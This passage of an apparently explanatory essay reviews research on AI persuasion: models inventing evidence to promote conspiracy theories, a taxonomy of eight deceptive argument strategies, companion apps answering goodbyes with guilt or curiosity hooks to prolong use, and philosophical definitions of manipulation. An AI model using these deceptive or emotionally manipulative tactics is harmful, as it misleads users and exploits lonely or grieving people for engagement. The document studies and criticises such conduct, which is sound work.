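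The models' accuracy was again uneven. In all three countries, they made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), point out that this happened "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". Participants did know that the AI would try to persuade them, but voters outside an experiment may not.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

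Informed people disagree on many of the positions in those studies. Costello and colleagues asked whether models could persuade just as well when the conclusion was almost certainly false.

Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. Each participant then talked with an AI that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

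In the first experiment, the team used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the sizes of these changes did not differ significantly. Ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, did about as well in both directions. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and was 99% confident after the model supplied fabricated evidence.

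The table gives results for models instructed to argue for the conspiracy. GPT-5.2 and the three models above it appeared in the fourth experiment.

| Model | Instruction about evidence | Change in belief (points) | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | May invent it | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | May invent it | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | Must be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% |
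| Claude Opus 4.6 | May invent it | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | May invent it | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | May invent it | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | May invent it | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Models that made more false claims were not consistently more persuasive. Claude's claims were false less than half as often as Gemini's, but Claude changed people's beliefs more. GPT-5.2 stood out because it mostly didn't follow the instruction to argue for the conspiracy. It argued against the conspiracy in 62.5% of its conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%.

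In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it always to use accurate and truthful arguments. This cut its effect on belief by almost two-thirds when it was meant to argue for a conspiracy theory, while its arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as before. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was meant to promote the theory, the model didn't try to, often because presenting accurate facts led it to argue the other side. In those conversations, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, belief still rose, but 64% as much as it had with ordinary GPT-4o.

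Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's failure to comply, but based on their figures, noncompliance seems to explain only about half of it. If belief had risen in every conversation by as much as it did in the compliant ones, the average gain would have been nearly 8 points, roughly midway between 11.9 and 4.6. The comparison is also limited because the team recruited the third group separately and did not preregister that experiment.

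The effect that remained after the accuracy instruction is the best evidence in these studies for paltering. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. Fact-checking individual claims would do little to prevent such persuasion, since there may be no false claim to flag.

### Eight deceptive strategies

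Yeo and colleagues collected 3,360 arguments from Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models that were allowed to deceive, and sorted the deceptive patterns into eight strategies. Each strategy falls under one of Aristotle's headings and one of three ways of distorting information. *Falsification* is presenting something false as true, *concealment* is holding back something relevant, and *equivocation* is being vague or evasive.

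| Strategy | Appeal | Distortion | What the message does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Logos | Falsification | Invents facts or presents only part of the data |
| Logical fallacies | Logos | Equivocation | Draws a conclusion that the premises don't support |
| Topic manipulation | Logos | Equivocation | Attacks a distorted version of the other side, or the people on it |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Logos | Concealment | Keeps a claim vague and demands that opponents disprove it |
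| Emotional manipulation | Pathos | Equivocation | Uses strong feelings to bypass judgement |
| Appeal to social norms | Pathos | Concealment | Relies on majority opinion or tradition instead of proof |
| Manipulative framing | Pathos | Equivocation | Chooses words and metaphors that bias interpretation |
| Authority misuse | Ethos | Falsification | Invents, misquotes or misapplies expert opinion |

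Half of the strategies are therefore corrupted arguments from reasons. But the categories are broad. Information manipulation covers both making up facts and presenting true ones selectively, so an experiment on it can't show which of the two caused the effect.

The researchers tested the strategies on 602 people, divided into ten groups. Eight groups read messages that each used a single strategy, one read messages that combined three strategies, and a control group read messages that relied only on facts. Every participant read ten messages of 250 to 300 words, five supporting their existing view and five opposing it. They rated their agreement on a seven-point scale before and after each message.

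Information manipulation was the most successful strategy against people's existing views, shifting opinion in the intended direction 69.7% of the time. Uncertainty exploitation was second, at 57.3%. Both are forms of logos, and they are the only strategies for which Yeo and colleagues report a significantly larger change than the factual messages produced. Participants were harder to persuade if they knew more about the topic or did better on a short test of whether people override a tempting wrong answer.

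The researchers also stress that several strategies worked much better when they opposed a participant's view than when they supported it. Some of that difference probably comes from the scale, since a person who starts at 6 out of 7 can move up by only one point but down by five. The comparison with the factual messages is more informative because it holds the direction of the argument constant.

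Ten further participants thought aloud as they read. One called a statistic "too absurdly high" but, leaving the numbers aside, still found the claim possible. Another doubted the emissions figures but still moved from strongly opposing a ban on petrol cars to being neutral. Both readers noticed a bad premise but kept some of the conclusion. Among participants in the main experiment who changed their minds, 52.8% said the AI's answer felt like logical reasoning, which was the most common explanation.

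### Responding to evidence and to its appearance

These results can be read optimistically. AI was most persuasive in these experiments when it offered facts, which people can in principle weigh and reject. If it had changed minds mainly through flattery or fear, its success would be troubling whatever the topic. True conclusions should also have more and better evidence behind them, so a public that responds to evidence should end up closer to the truth.

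Some of Costello and colleagues' results support this. In their first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their conspiracy theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post and say how likely they would be to share it. After conversations against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations that promoted the theory raised that proportion by less than 9 points with any model, and the increases were not statistically significant.

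People in a conversation see claims and sources but can rarely tell whether they are real. Costello and colleagues call AI persuasion "truth-blind from the receiver's side". In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than the arguments against it, by 4.11 to 3.84 out of 5. Across all four experiments, participants tended to rate the AI higher when it argued against the conspiracy, so the ratings don't show that people prefer to be misled. But average belief moved about as far towards false conclusions as away from them unless the model held back.

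Both readings can be right, because people respond to reasons but judge them partly by signs such as detail, sources and coherence. Relying on those signs is sensible when a well-documented case takes effort to fake. Someone using a language model can produce them for any conclusion with almost no effort, so they become a less reliable guide to whether the case is sound.

Corrections can undo the effect of the deception. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted each false claim. Belief in the conspiracy fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. However, the second chatbot had the full transcript and spoke to people straight after the deception, and few people misled by a chatbot outside an experiment will get the same help.

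## Arguments that appeal to emotion

An appeal to emotion tries to make people feel something, such as fear, pity or guilt, so that they will believe or do something. Logic textbooks have traditionally treated such appeals as fallacies, or errors in reasoning. Common ones include *ad misericordiam* (an appeal to pity), *ad baculum* ("to the stick", an appeal to fear, usually through a threat) and *ad populum* (an appeal to popular feeling). On this view, how people feel about a claim has no bearing on whether it is true. On a rival view, emotions are responses to facts and can be appropriate or mistaken, so someone who feels no fear on learning that the building they are in is on fire has failed to grasp the situation.

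Aristotle seems to both condemn and accept appeals to emotion. At the start of the *Rhetoric*, he complains that earlier handbooks taught speakers to stir up pity and anger instead of addressing the case. He says that doing this to a juror is like bending a ruler before measuring with it. One chapter later, he lists the audience's emotions among the three proper means of persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* reviews several explanations for the conflict. Some scholars thought the two chapters came from different stages of his career. Others think he objected mainly to ready-made emotional passages that a speaker could drop into any speech. If the second explanation is right, Aristotle would let speakers arouse emotion as long as they do it by talking about the matter at hand.

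Aristotle's definition of anger shows how that could work. Anger, he says, is a painful desire for revenge for an undeserved slight. To make citizens angry with a neighbouring city, a speaker therefore has to convince them that the city slighted them and that they didn't deserve it. An opponent can dispute both claims. But the *Rhetoric* doesn't discuss whether the emotions a speaker arouses are appropriate.

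Walton (1992) used 56 case studies in *The Place of Emotion in Argument* to argue that critics should judge each emotional appeal on its merits, as reasonable, weak or fallacious. He considered calling an appeal fallacious a serious charge, which critics must support with evidence from the text and its context.

In his 1995 review of Walton's *The Place of Emotion in Argument*, the philosopher John Deigh accepts Walton's main claim but adds that unemotional language can mislead too, because a flat description of a terrible situation gives a false idea of how bad it is. He also distinguishes two faults. Suppose a lawyer asks a judge not to send a client to prison. The client's illness is relevant because prison is harder on the sick, but if the lawyer exaggerates it, the judge's sympathy will be *inflated*. If the lawyer describes the hard lives of the client's ancestors, the sympathy will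 be *misplaced*, because those lives have no bearing on the sentence.

Deigh rejects Walton's idea that whether an argument is fallacious depends on the kind of dialogue it belongs to. He says that a bad inference is bad in any conversation, and that many modern arguments come from sources we can't talk back to, such as editorials and advertisements. The first point still seems right. The second is weaker now because people do talk back to chatbots, and whether they came for advice or for company affects the purpose of a reply.

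### When an emotion fits the facts

Philosophers call an emotion *fitting* when its object merits it. Fear fits real danger, and guilt fits real wrongdoing. The emotion must also be of the right strength. Mason's *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* gives the example of Josephine, who feels only slightly ashamed of something very shameful. Her shame has the right object but is too weak to be fitting.

Mason argues that the strength of an emotion includes how much it occupies someone's attention and how urgently it moves them to act. He imagines Tony, who knows that something is only mildly dangerous but can think of nothing else and is desperate to get away. Tony's fear is excessive even though he has the facts right. A chatbot could cause the same kind of fear by describing a small risk accurately but bringing it up in every reply.

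These ideas suggest three checks for an emotional appeal:

1. Are the facts behind the emotion true?
2. Does the emotion bear on the decision?
3. Is its strength in proportion to the facts?

For the second check, it helps to know what an emotion moves people to do. Mason says that the goal of fear is to become safe and the goal of guilt is to make amends. Fear of lung cancer is therefore a reason to stop smoking, which makes the smoker safer, but it isn't a reason to buy a brand of coffee that shows a diseased lung in its advertisement.

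The first and third checks overlap, because calling a manageable setback a disaster is both disproportionate and false. But a message can fail the third check without making any false statements.

### Three matched pairs

Suppose a migraine drug raises a patient's yearly risk of a blood clot from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. An assistant might write, "Clots are rare with this drug, about 2 in 10,000 people a year, but they can kill. Get emergency help if you are suddenly short of breath." Or it might write, "This drug doubles your risk of a clot, and clots kill. Who would look after your children?"

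Both messages appeal to fear, neither states anything false, and the danger they describe is relevant to whether the patient should take the drug. The second message encourages more fear than the danger warrants, because the doubled risk amounts to one extra case a year for every 10,000 patients and the message omits the figures that would show this. The first message should still frighten the patient a little, since someone who isn't alarmed by sudden breathlessness may stay at home instead of seeking help.

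An AI might tell a user, "You'd be letting your sister down if you stayed at home on Saturday." Guilt is warranted if he promised to help her move house that day, but not if she has hired movers and never asked him. An annotator who saw only that sentence would correctly label it an appeal to guilt in both cases, so the label doesn't show whether the guilt is warranted.

Guilt can also be fitting but irrelevant. If the user had forgotten his sister's birthday, he might have good reason to feel guilty. An assistant that reminded him of it to sell him a premium subscription would fail the second check, because subscribing would not make amends to her.

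An emotional reply can offer comfort without arguing for anything. For example, a man tells a chatbot that his wife of forty-one years has died, and it replies, "I'm so sorry. Forty-one years is a long time to have someone to talk to at breakfast." Deigh points out that a fallacy is a defect in reasoning, so an emotional appeal that isn't part of an argument can't be a fallacy. He gives the example of a politician who rallies supporters without trying to prove anything.

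Later the man says he is going to bed, and the chatbot replies, "Don't go yet. Nobody else understands how much you miss her." This reply fails the first two checks, because the chatbot can't know that nobody else understands, and missing his wife is no reason to put off sleep.

A subtler reply, such as "I'd love to hear how you two met", would be harder to judge because it makes no claim about the man or his wife, and he may well want to talk. Whether it is comfort or a way to keep him talking depends on facts outside the text, such as whether the company trained the chatbot to prolong conversations and whether the chatbot replies this way every time he tries to leave.

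Passing the checks also doesn't make an appeal acceptable, because they test only whether the emotion is accurate, and arousing an accurate emotion may still be wrong. Mason notes that it may be wrong for a recently widowed parent to feel all the grief that would be fitting, because this could further harm the children. A review of *Rational Sentimentalism*, a book by the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, makes the similar point that a racist joke can be funny even though there are moral reasons not to be amused.

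### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

Companies already sell chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied what these chatbots write when a user tries to leave. They found that nearly a quarter of users of three such apps say goodbye before they go, which gives the app a chance to respond.

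The researchers then collected 200 replies from each of six apps by sending a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", after four exchanges in each conversation. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six manipulative tactics and agreed almost perfectly.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one of the tactics. PolyBuzz had the highest rate (59%), followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, used none. Including it lowers the overall rate to 31%. Tangermann's *Dark Pattern Trap* gives 43%, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.

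To measure the effect of these replies, the team had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

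| Tactic | Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | Wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
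| Pressure to respond | Complains of not getting an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |

Some replies in the audit used more than one tactic. The sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3% and wasn't part of the experiments. The later experiment used a slightly different neutral farewell ("Okay. That's all for now").

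De Freitas and colleagues emphasise that manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is large partly because people who got a neutral farewell hardly ever wrote back. The most effective farewell kept people in the conversation for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after the neutral one. An extra minute or so matters little on one evening, but a chatbot can do this every evening, and Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that Chai and Replika have millions of active users.

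The emotions that the replies seemed designed to arouse don't explain why people stayed. Enjoyment didn't account for any of the effects, and neither did guilt, even when Jessie claimed to need the user. People who saw the "one more thing" message stayed out of curiosity. Anger helped explain the extra messages after the manipulative replies, and one participant wrote back, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, 43% of people answered politely and 75% repeated that they were leaving. The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence that the replies worked, because participants rated their own feelings afterwards.

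The finding about guilt may not apply to regular users either. Jessie was a stranger, whereas about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to an earlier study by De Freitas cited in the Harvard Gazette. In a further experiment, it made no difference whether the conversation lasted 5 or 15 minutes, but that experiment tested only the "one more thing" message.

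"I exist solely for you" fails the first check, because a commercial chatbot exists to serve many people and earn money. "One more thing" is harder to judge, since a nurse might say it to a patient who is leaving and then mention something important. The researchers call it manipulative largely because of when it appears and what it does, and readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell.

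But readers were no more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it or hold the company liable after the "one more thing" message than after the neutral one. So the tactic that kept people longest caused the least measurable backlash against the company. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that its polite tone hides the manipulation. A later summary of the research, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive manipulative intent, so noticing the tactic offers some protection.

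### Emotional tone and emotional argument

The "one more thing" message contains no emotional words. Emotional tone comes from wording and style, while an emotional argument uses a feeling, or facts meant to arouse one, as a reason for a conclusion. A message can have an emotional tone without making an emotional argument, or the reverse.

The fourth retirement reply, about the cold room and the heating bill, is an argument from fear, though it is plainly worded. A reply that began "I'm thrilled to tell you that this fund charges only 0.2%!" would have an emotional tone, but its argument would be about fees. One way to tell an emotional argument from an emotional tone is to remove the emotional wording and see whether the reason still appeals to emotion. "You may be unable to afford heating when you are old" still appeals to fear, while the fund reply without "thrilled" is still about fees.

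Scholars have also treated emotive words and appeals to emotion separately. Curtis notes in *Emotive Language in Argumentation*, a review of a 2014 book by Fabrizio Macagno and Walton, that the book concentrates on emotive words and seldom mentions fallacious appeals to emotion, whereas Walton's 1992 book did the reverse. The separation isn't complete, however. Deigh points out that calling an endurable loss a "tragedy" misdescribes how bad it is, so replacing the word changes the claim as well as the tone.

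Counting words measures a text's tone much better than its argument. *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and Anthropic to persuade someone about issues such as abortion, the death penalty and climate change. It asked for emotional arguments in some prompts, rational ones in others, and just arguments in a baseline prompt. The team then used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count software to calculate the percentage of words in preset categories, treating words about feelings as signs of emotional persuasion and words about thinking as signs of rational persuasion.

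The emotional prompts produced more words for anxiety and sadness, but also more of the "rational" words than the rational prompts did. The researchers call this a paradox and suggest that emotional prompts can lead models to write complex rational arguments.

The word categories may explain much of it, since they cover insight, tentativeness, gaps between what is and what might be, and all-or-nothing thinking. The sentence "Think how you would feel if you never saw her again" has a word from each category ("think", "if", "would", "never") but offers no evidence. By contrast, anger words appeared more often under the rational prompts than the emotional ones, perhaps because even a calm argument about the death penalty needs angry words to describe crimes and people's reactions to them.

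Comparisons with the baseline are less reliable. The emotional and rational prompts specified the listener's gender and a personality trait, but the baseline prompt didn't, so differences from the baseline could come from those details or from the type of argument requested. The baseline replies might have shown how often models choose emotional arguments when nobody asks for them, but the team only counted the words in those replies and didn't label their arguments. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

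Four of the researchers also read 517 of the emotional and rational replies and marked which of Cialdini's six principles of influence each one used, counting a principle only if at least three of them agreed. They found social proof in 59% of replies and appeals to authority in 46%. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues report that emotional prompts led to more social proof, liking, scarcity, and commitment and consistency, while rational prompts mostly produced authority and social proof. An appeal to social proof, such as "Most people your age have switched", could therefore come from a model told to be emotional or rational.

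*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farre, 2024) compared arguments by people and language models from an experiment with 1,251 participants. The models used more moral language, both positive and negative, but the emotional content of the arguments didn't differ significantly. This result is now mainly of historical interest, and because it came from sentiment analysis, it doesn't establish that people and models used emotional arguments equally often.

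For a chatbot that talks to grieving people, counting emotional words could reverse the ranking an auditor would want. The count would rise with "I'm so sorry for your loss" but not with "before you go, I want to say one more thing."

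## What makes an argument manipulative

Whether a line like "before you go, I want to say one more thing" is manipulative depends on how manipulation is defined. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, and even some ordinary cases count as manipulation under one but not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from whether manipulation is wrong. Few philosophers think it always is, since an interrogator might be justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing the location of a bomb.

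Philosophers usually test a definition of manipulation on examples. A definition is *over-inclusive* if it covers influences that aren't manipulative, and *under-inclusive* if it misses some that are. An assistant trained to avoid everything an over-inclusive definition covers might stop warning people about real dangers. If the definition were under-inclusive, the assistant would go on manipulating people in the ways the definition missed.

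### Bypassing reason

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes the dominant view as the idea that manipulators bypass or subvert their targets' ability to reason. To *bypass* someone's reason is to influence them without engaging it at all. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as most people imagine it, in which a message flashes up too briefly for viewers to notice and they find themselves wanting a Coke. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such methods are almost certainly far less effective than their reputation.)

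Taken literally, the definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason misses many kinds of manipulation. Liars, flatterers and nags all give their targets something to think about, and a lie works only if the target draws conclusions from it. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as bypassing reason, but that would include a graphic picture on a cigarette packet that tells smokers nothing new, or a parent who asks, "How would you feel if someone did that to you?" Defenders could widen "reason" to include some emotional responses, but they would still have to say which emotional appeals are manipulative, which the definition was supposed to settle.

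To *subvert* someone's reason is to make it work badly. In one of Gorin's examples, officials want a law that will strengthen their grip on power and enrich their backers. They first use a compliant media to frighten the public, so that people still deliberate about the law but give too much weight to safety.

In Gorin's most surprising counterexample, every argument is good. Suppose someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To earn your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If you later read about the plan in his journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you. Nobody could have found the fault by examining his arguments, even if you made a mistake by trusting a would-be liar.

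### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that its targets aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their definition.

Another of Gorin's cases fits this definition well. A ninety-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment that her doctor has already decided not to give her. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down. She hears the figure but doesn't notice how its framing influences her. The retirement reply that left out the ten-year record also fits the definition.

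Defining manipulation as covert influence is too narrow, because some manipulation, such as nagging, is obvious. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of the "roach motel", a website design that makes a service tiresome to cancel. Customers who give up halfway often know what the company is doing. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding the intention. The ratings of hidden intentions in Muir and colleagues' survey also count against requiring covertness.

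Defining manipulation as hidden influence also covers too much. People constantly rely on mental shortcuts they don't notice, and an influence that works through one of these may be harmless. How much the definition covers depends on what has to be hidden. If it is how a message was produced, every unlabelled AI-written text is manipulative, including a bus timetable.

Klenk also objects on moral grounds to defining manipulation as hidden. Under that definition, influence stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it. Klenk argues that this encourages regulators to teach potential victims to be more alert, when they should be restraining the manipulators.

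### Trickery, and Barnhill's revision

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone who adjusts levers in the target's mind. The levers are beliefs, desires and emotions, and each has an ideal setting:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant.
- Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do.
- Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it.

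To manipulate someone is to try to move their beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator believes is ideal for them, even if the attempt fails. The manipulator's belief matters here in the same way that lying depends on what the liar believes is true.

Noggle's strongest example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who relies heavily on insinuation and misleading evidence, such as a misplaced handkerchief, to make Othello believe his wife is unfaithful and to stir up groundless jealousy. Noggle's account also explains how someone can manipulate with true statements. He imagines a couple, Jack and Jill, deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to cut jobs, because he expects her to give in more easily when she is anxious. The possible job cuts are a real worry, but they have no bearing on which family to visit.

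On this account, no list of techniques can separate manipulation from acceptable influence, because the same technique can move someone toward or away from the response the speaker thinks is appropriate. Noggle says you don't manipulate a friend by vividly describing starving children if you want him to feel as much sympathy as you think they deserve. A fraudster might use the same description to make him feel so much sympathy that he stops asking where the money goes.

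Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes two cases that this account has trouble explaining. In the first, a husband who cooks badly pressures his wife by saying, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." He seems to be manipulating her, but he needn't want her to believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate. In the second, a politician wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment, although she doesn't care about it. Voters who accept good arguments for a true conclusion haven't fallen short of any ideal.

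Noggle has since extended his account to cover pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now says that manipulators induce mistakes, and that giving in against your own better judgement is one of them. This fits the case of the parent who buys the phone after the tenth request while still thinking it a bad idea. It fits the wife's case less well, because she may sensibly judge that eating a bad dinner is better than letting her husband hurt himself.

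In the workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill argues that Noggle's original account of manipulation was nearly right but too broad. Suppose an adviser persuades a president to approve torture by pointing out that looking tough will help him win re-election. That may be a terrible reason to approve torture, but Barnhill doesn't think the adviser has manipulated him. She thinks it is manipulation if the adviser instead plays on the president's insecurity by flattering his image of himself as a tough guy.

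She therefore adds the condition that the target must fall short of the ideals in a way that is typically against his or her own interests, or likely to be so in the circumstances. In one of her examples, a seller who bakes cookies before showing a house is using the smell to manipulate the buyers, but a bakery that puts fresh cookies in an open window isn't manipulating people in the street. A plausible explanation is that the smell is evidence about the cookies but not about the house.

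The word "typically" allows for manipulation that benefits its target. In another example, a nurse gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by asking flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" Barnhill calls this manipulation even though the medicine is good for him. Presumably, letting a flirtatious remark settle a medical decision is usually a bad idea, even if it helps this patient. But "typically" is vague, and her definition still doesn't cover the politician with the good arguments.

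### Pressure short of coercion

Other philosophers place manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear she will be upset if her patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but he is intimidated and agrees in order to stay on good terms with her. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward.

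On the pressure account, a manipulator makes refusal unpleasant, but not so unpleasant that nobody could reasonably be expected to resist. This covers nagging, sulking, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. The account doesn't cover Iago, who deceives Othello without pressuring him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most supporters of the account claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

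The account can also count legitimate arguments as manipulative. A plumber who says she will take another job if you don't book today is putting pressure on you, but if her diary really is filling up, she is also giving you useful information.

One solution is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This covers more examples, but it wrongly counts as manipulative anything that either part alone would wrongly count. Klenk also raises the practical problem that remedies for one kind of manipulation may not work for another. A disclaimer may help against hidden influence, but it doesn't help a customer who already knows that the company has made cancelling difficult.

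Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks no set of conditions will fit every case of manipulation. He treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting a psychological vulnerability or lacking transparency. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, so there is no sharp line between manipulation and other kinds of influence.

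### Indifference to reasons

In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk argues that what all these cases have in common is how the manipulator chooses a method. He counts influence as manipulative when it aims at some effect on the target and the influencer didn't choose the method out of a wish to reveal reasons to the target. Revealing reasons means helping people recognise the reasons they have and act on them, which a display of emotion can do just as an argument can.

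*Interpersonal Manipulation* asks whether the influencer would have switched methods if the one they used hadn't revealed any reasons. An honest persuader would have switched, while a manipulator would have kept using the method as long as it worked.

Klenk's account explains why the politician with good arguments is still manipulative, because he would have used bad ones if they had won more votes. It also counts nagging as manipulation, since a teenager who repeats a request isn't offering a new reason. An influencer doesn't need to be kind or unselfish to avoid manipulating people. Klenk thinks a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine isn't necessarily manipulating its readers, even if she cares nothing for them.

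The strongest objection to Klenk's test is that it covers too much. Suppose a barrister gives a jury a sound argument because it is the one most likely to win. If a weaker argument would have worked better, and court rules allowed it, she would have used that instead. By Klenk's test she is manipulating the jury, though most people would say she is doing her job. Klenk can accept this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. He says, for instance, that lovers may manipulate each other legitimately. But calling someone manipulative is then a much weaker criticism than it usually is.

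If Klenk is right, the wording of a message is weak evidence of manipulation. "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a reasonable reminder. He doubts that software could tell them apart without knowing why the speaker said it.

### Four test cases

In Gorin's example, Jones is running for US president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He regularly quotes scripture to support his policies, although he is very sceptical about God and the Bible.

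A job applicant who normally wears jeans puts on a suit for an interview.

In an example from Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father, Mike, thinks she should save her money, so he spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear". Janice can see exactly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip.

Klenk's digital health assistant looks at a user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal."

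The table shows how each definition applies to these cases. Most entries are inferences from the definitions, because the philosophers discuss only some of the combinations.

| Definition | Jones quotes scripture | Interview suit | Open guilt trip | Health assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
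| Hidden influence | Yes, his disbelief is hidden | No | No | Only if the user can't tell how the message works |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Yes | Only if the applicant means to mislead | Only if Mike thinks the guilt is excessive | Only if someone behind it thinks the shame is excessive |
| Barnhill | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| Pressure short of coercion | No | No | Yes | Probably, but mild |
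| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes | Yes, taken strictly | Probably | Depends on why the system shames users |

Jones doesn't bypass voters' reason because, as Gorin points out, his plan depends on them concluding that he is like them and that this is a reason to support him. Their reasoning is sensible, but it starts from a false belief that Jones has encouraged. Suppose a devout candidate gives the same speech. She isn't tricking anyone, so Noggle wouldn't call her a manipulator. Klenk still might if she chose the verses only because they did well in polls. An annotator would give both speeches the same label, because the candidates differ only in what they believe and why they chose the verses.

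Wearing a suit to a job interview tests whether a definition of manipulation is too broad, since hardly anyone thinks it is manipulative. The suit is a non-rational influence, because what people wear on one day is weak evidence of what they are usually like. But interviewers know that applicants dress up and can allow for it.

Klenk uses this case to argue that not everything between rational persuasion and coercion is manipulation, but it is also a problem for his own definition. The applicant wears the suit because suits help people get jobs, and he would probably wear it even if it revealed nothing about him. Klenk could reply that the suit shows the applicant knows what the employer expects, but his test depends on why the applicant chose the suit, not on whether it reveals anything.

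The guilt trip is the clearest counterexample to the hidden-influence definition. It also shows how much Noggle's account depends on what the influencer believes. If Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel terrible about frightening her parents, he is leading her towards the emotion he considers right, so on Noggle's account he isn't manipulating her. Barnhill compares this with a case in which Janice has embezzled money and Mike spends the weekend telling her to return it. Janice feels very guilty both times, but Barnhill counts only the holiday case as manipulation. The difference seems to be that Janice has done something wrong only in the embezzlement case.

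Klenk leaves open whether the health assistant is manipulative. One problem is that its message doesn't say what is wrong with the meal. He suggests comparing a system's message with the one it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons. Here, that might be, "This meal has 3 grams of salt, half the daily limit your doctor set." A large difference is evidence of indifference but not proof, because the user may have asked the assistant to be harsh.

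Even if the assistant improves the user's diet, its message is still manipulative on Barnhill's definition, because intense shame about one meal is out of proportion and reacting that way is typically bad for people. The benefits of the heart medicine didn't rule out manipulation in the nurse's case either.

Barnhill's definition seems to fit common judgements about these cases best. Its main weakness is that it can't explain how anyone could manipulate people with good arguments. Klenk's definition can, but it also counts the suit as manipulation.

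### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

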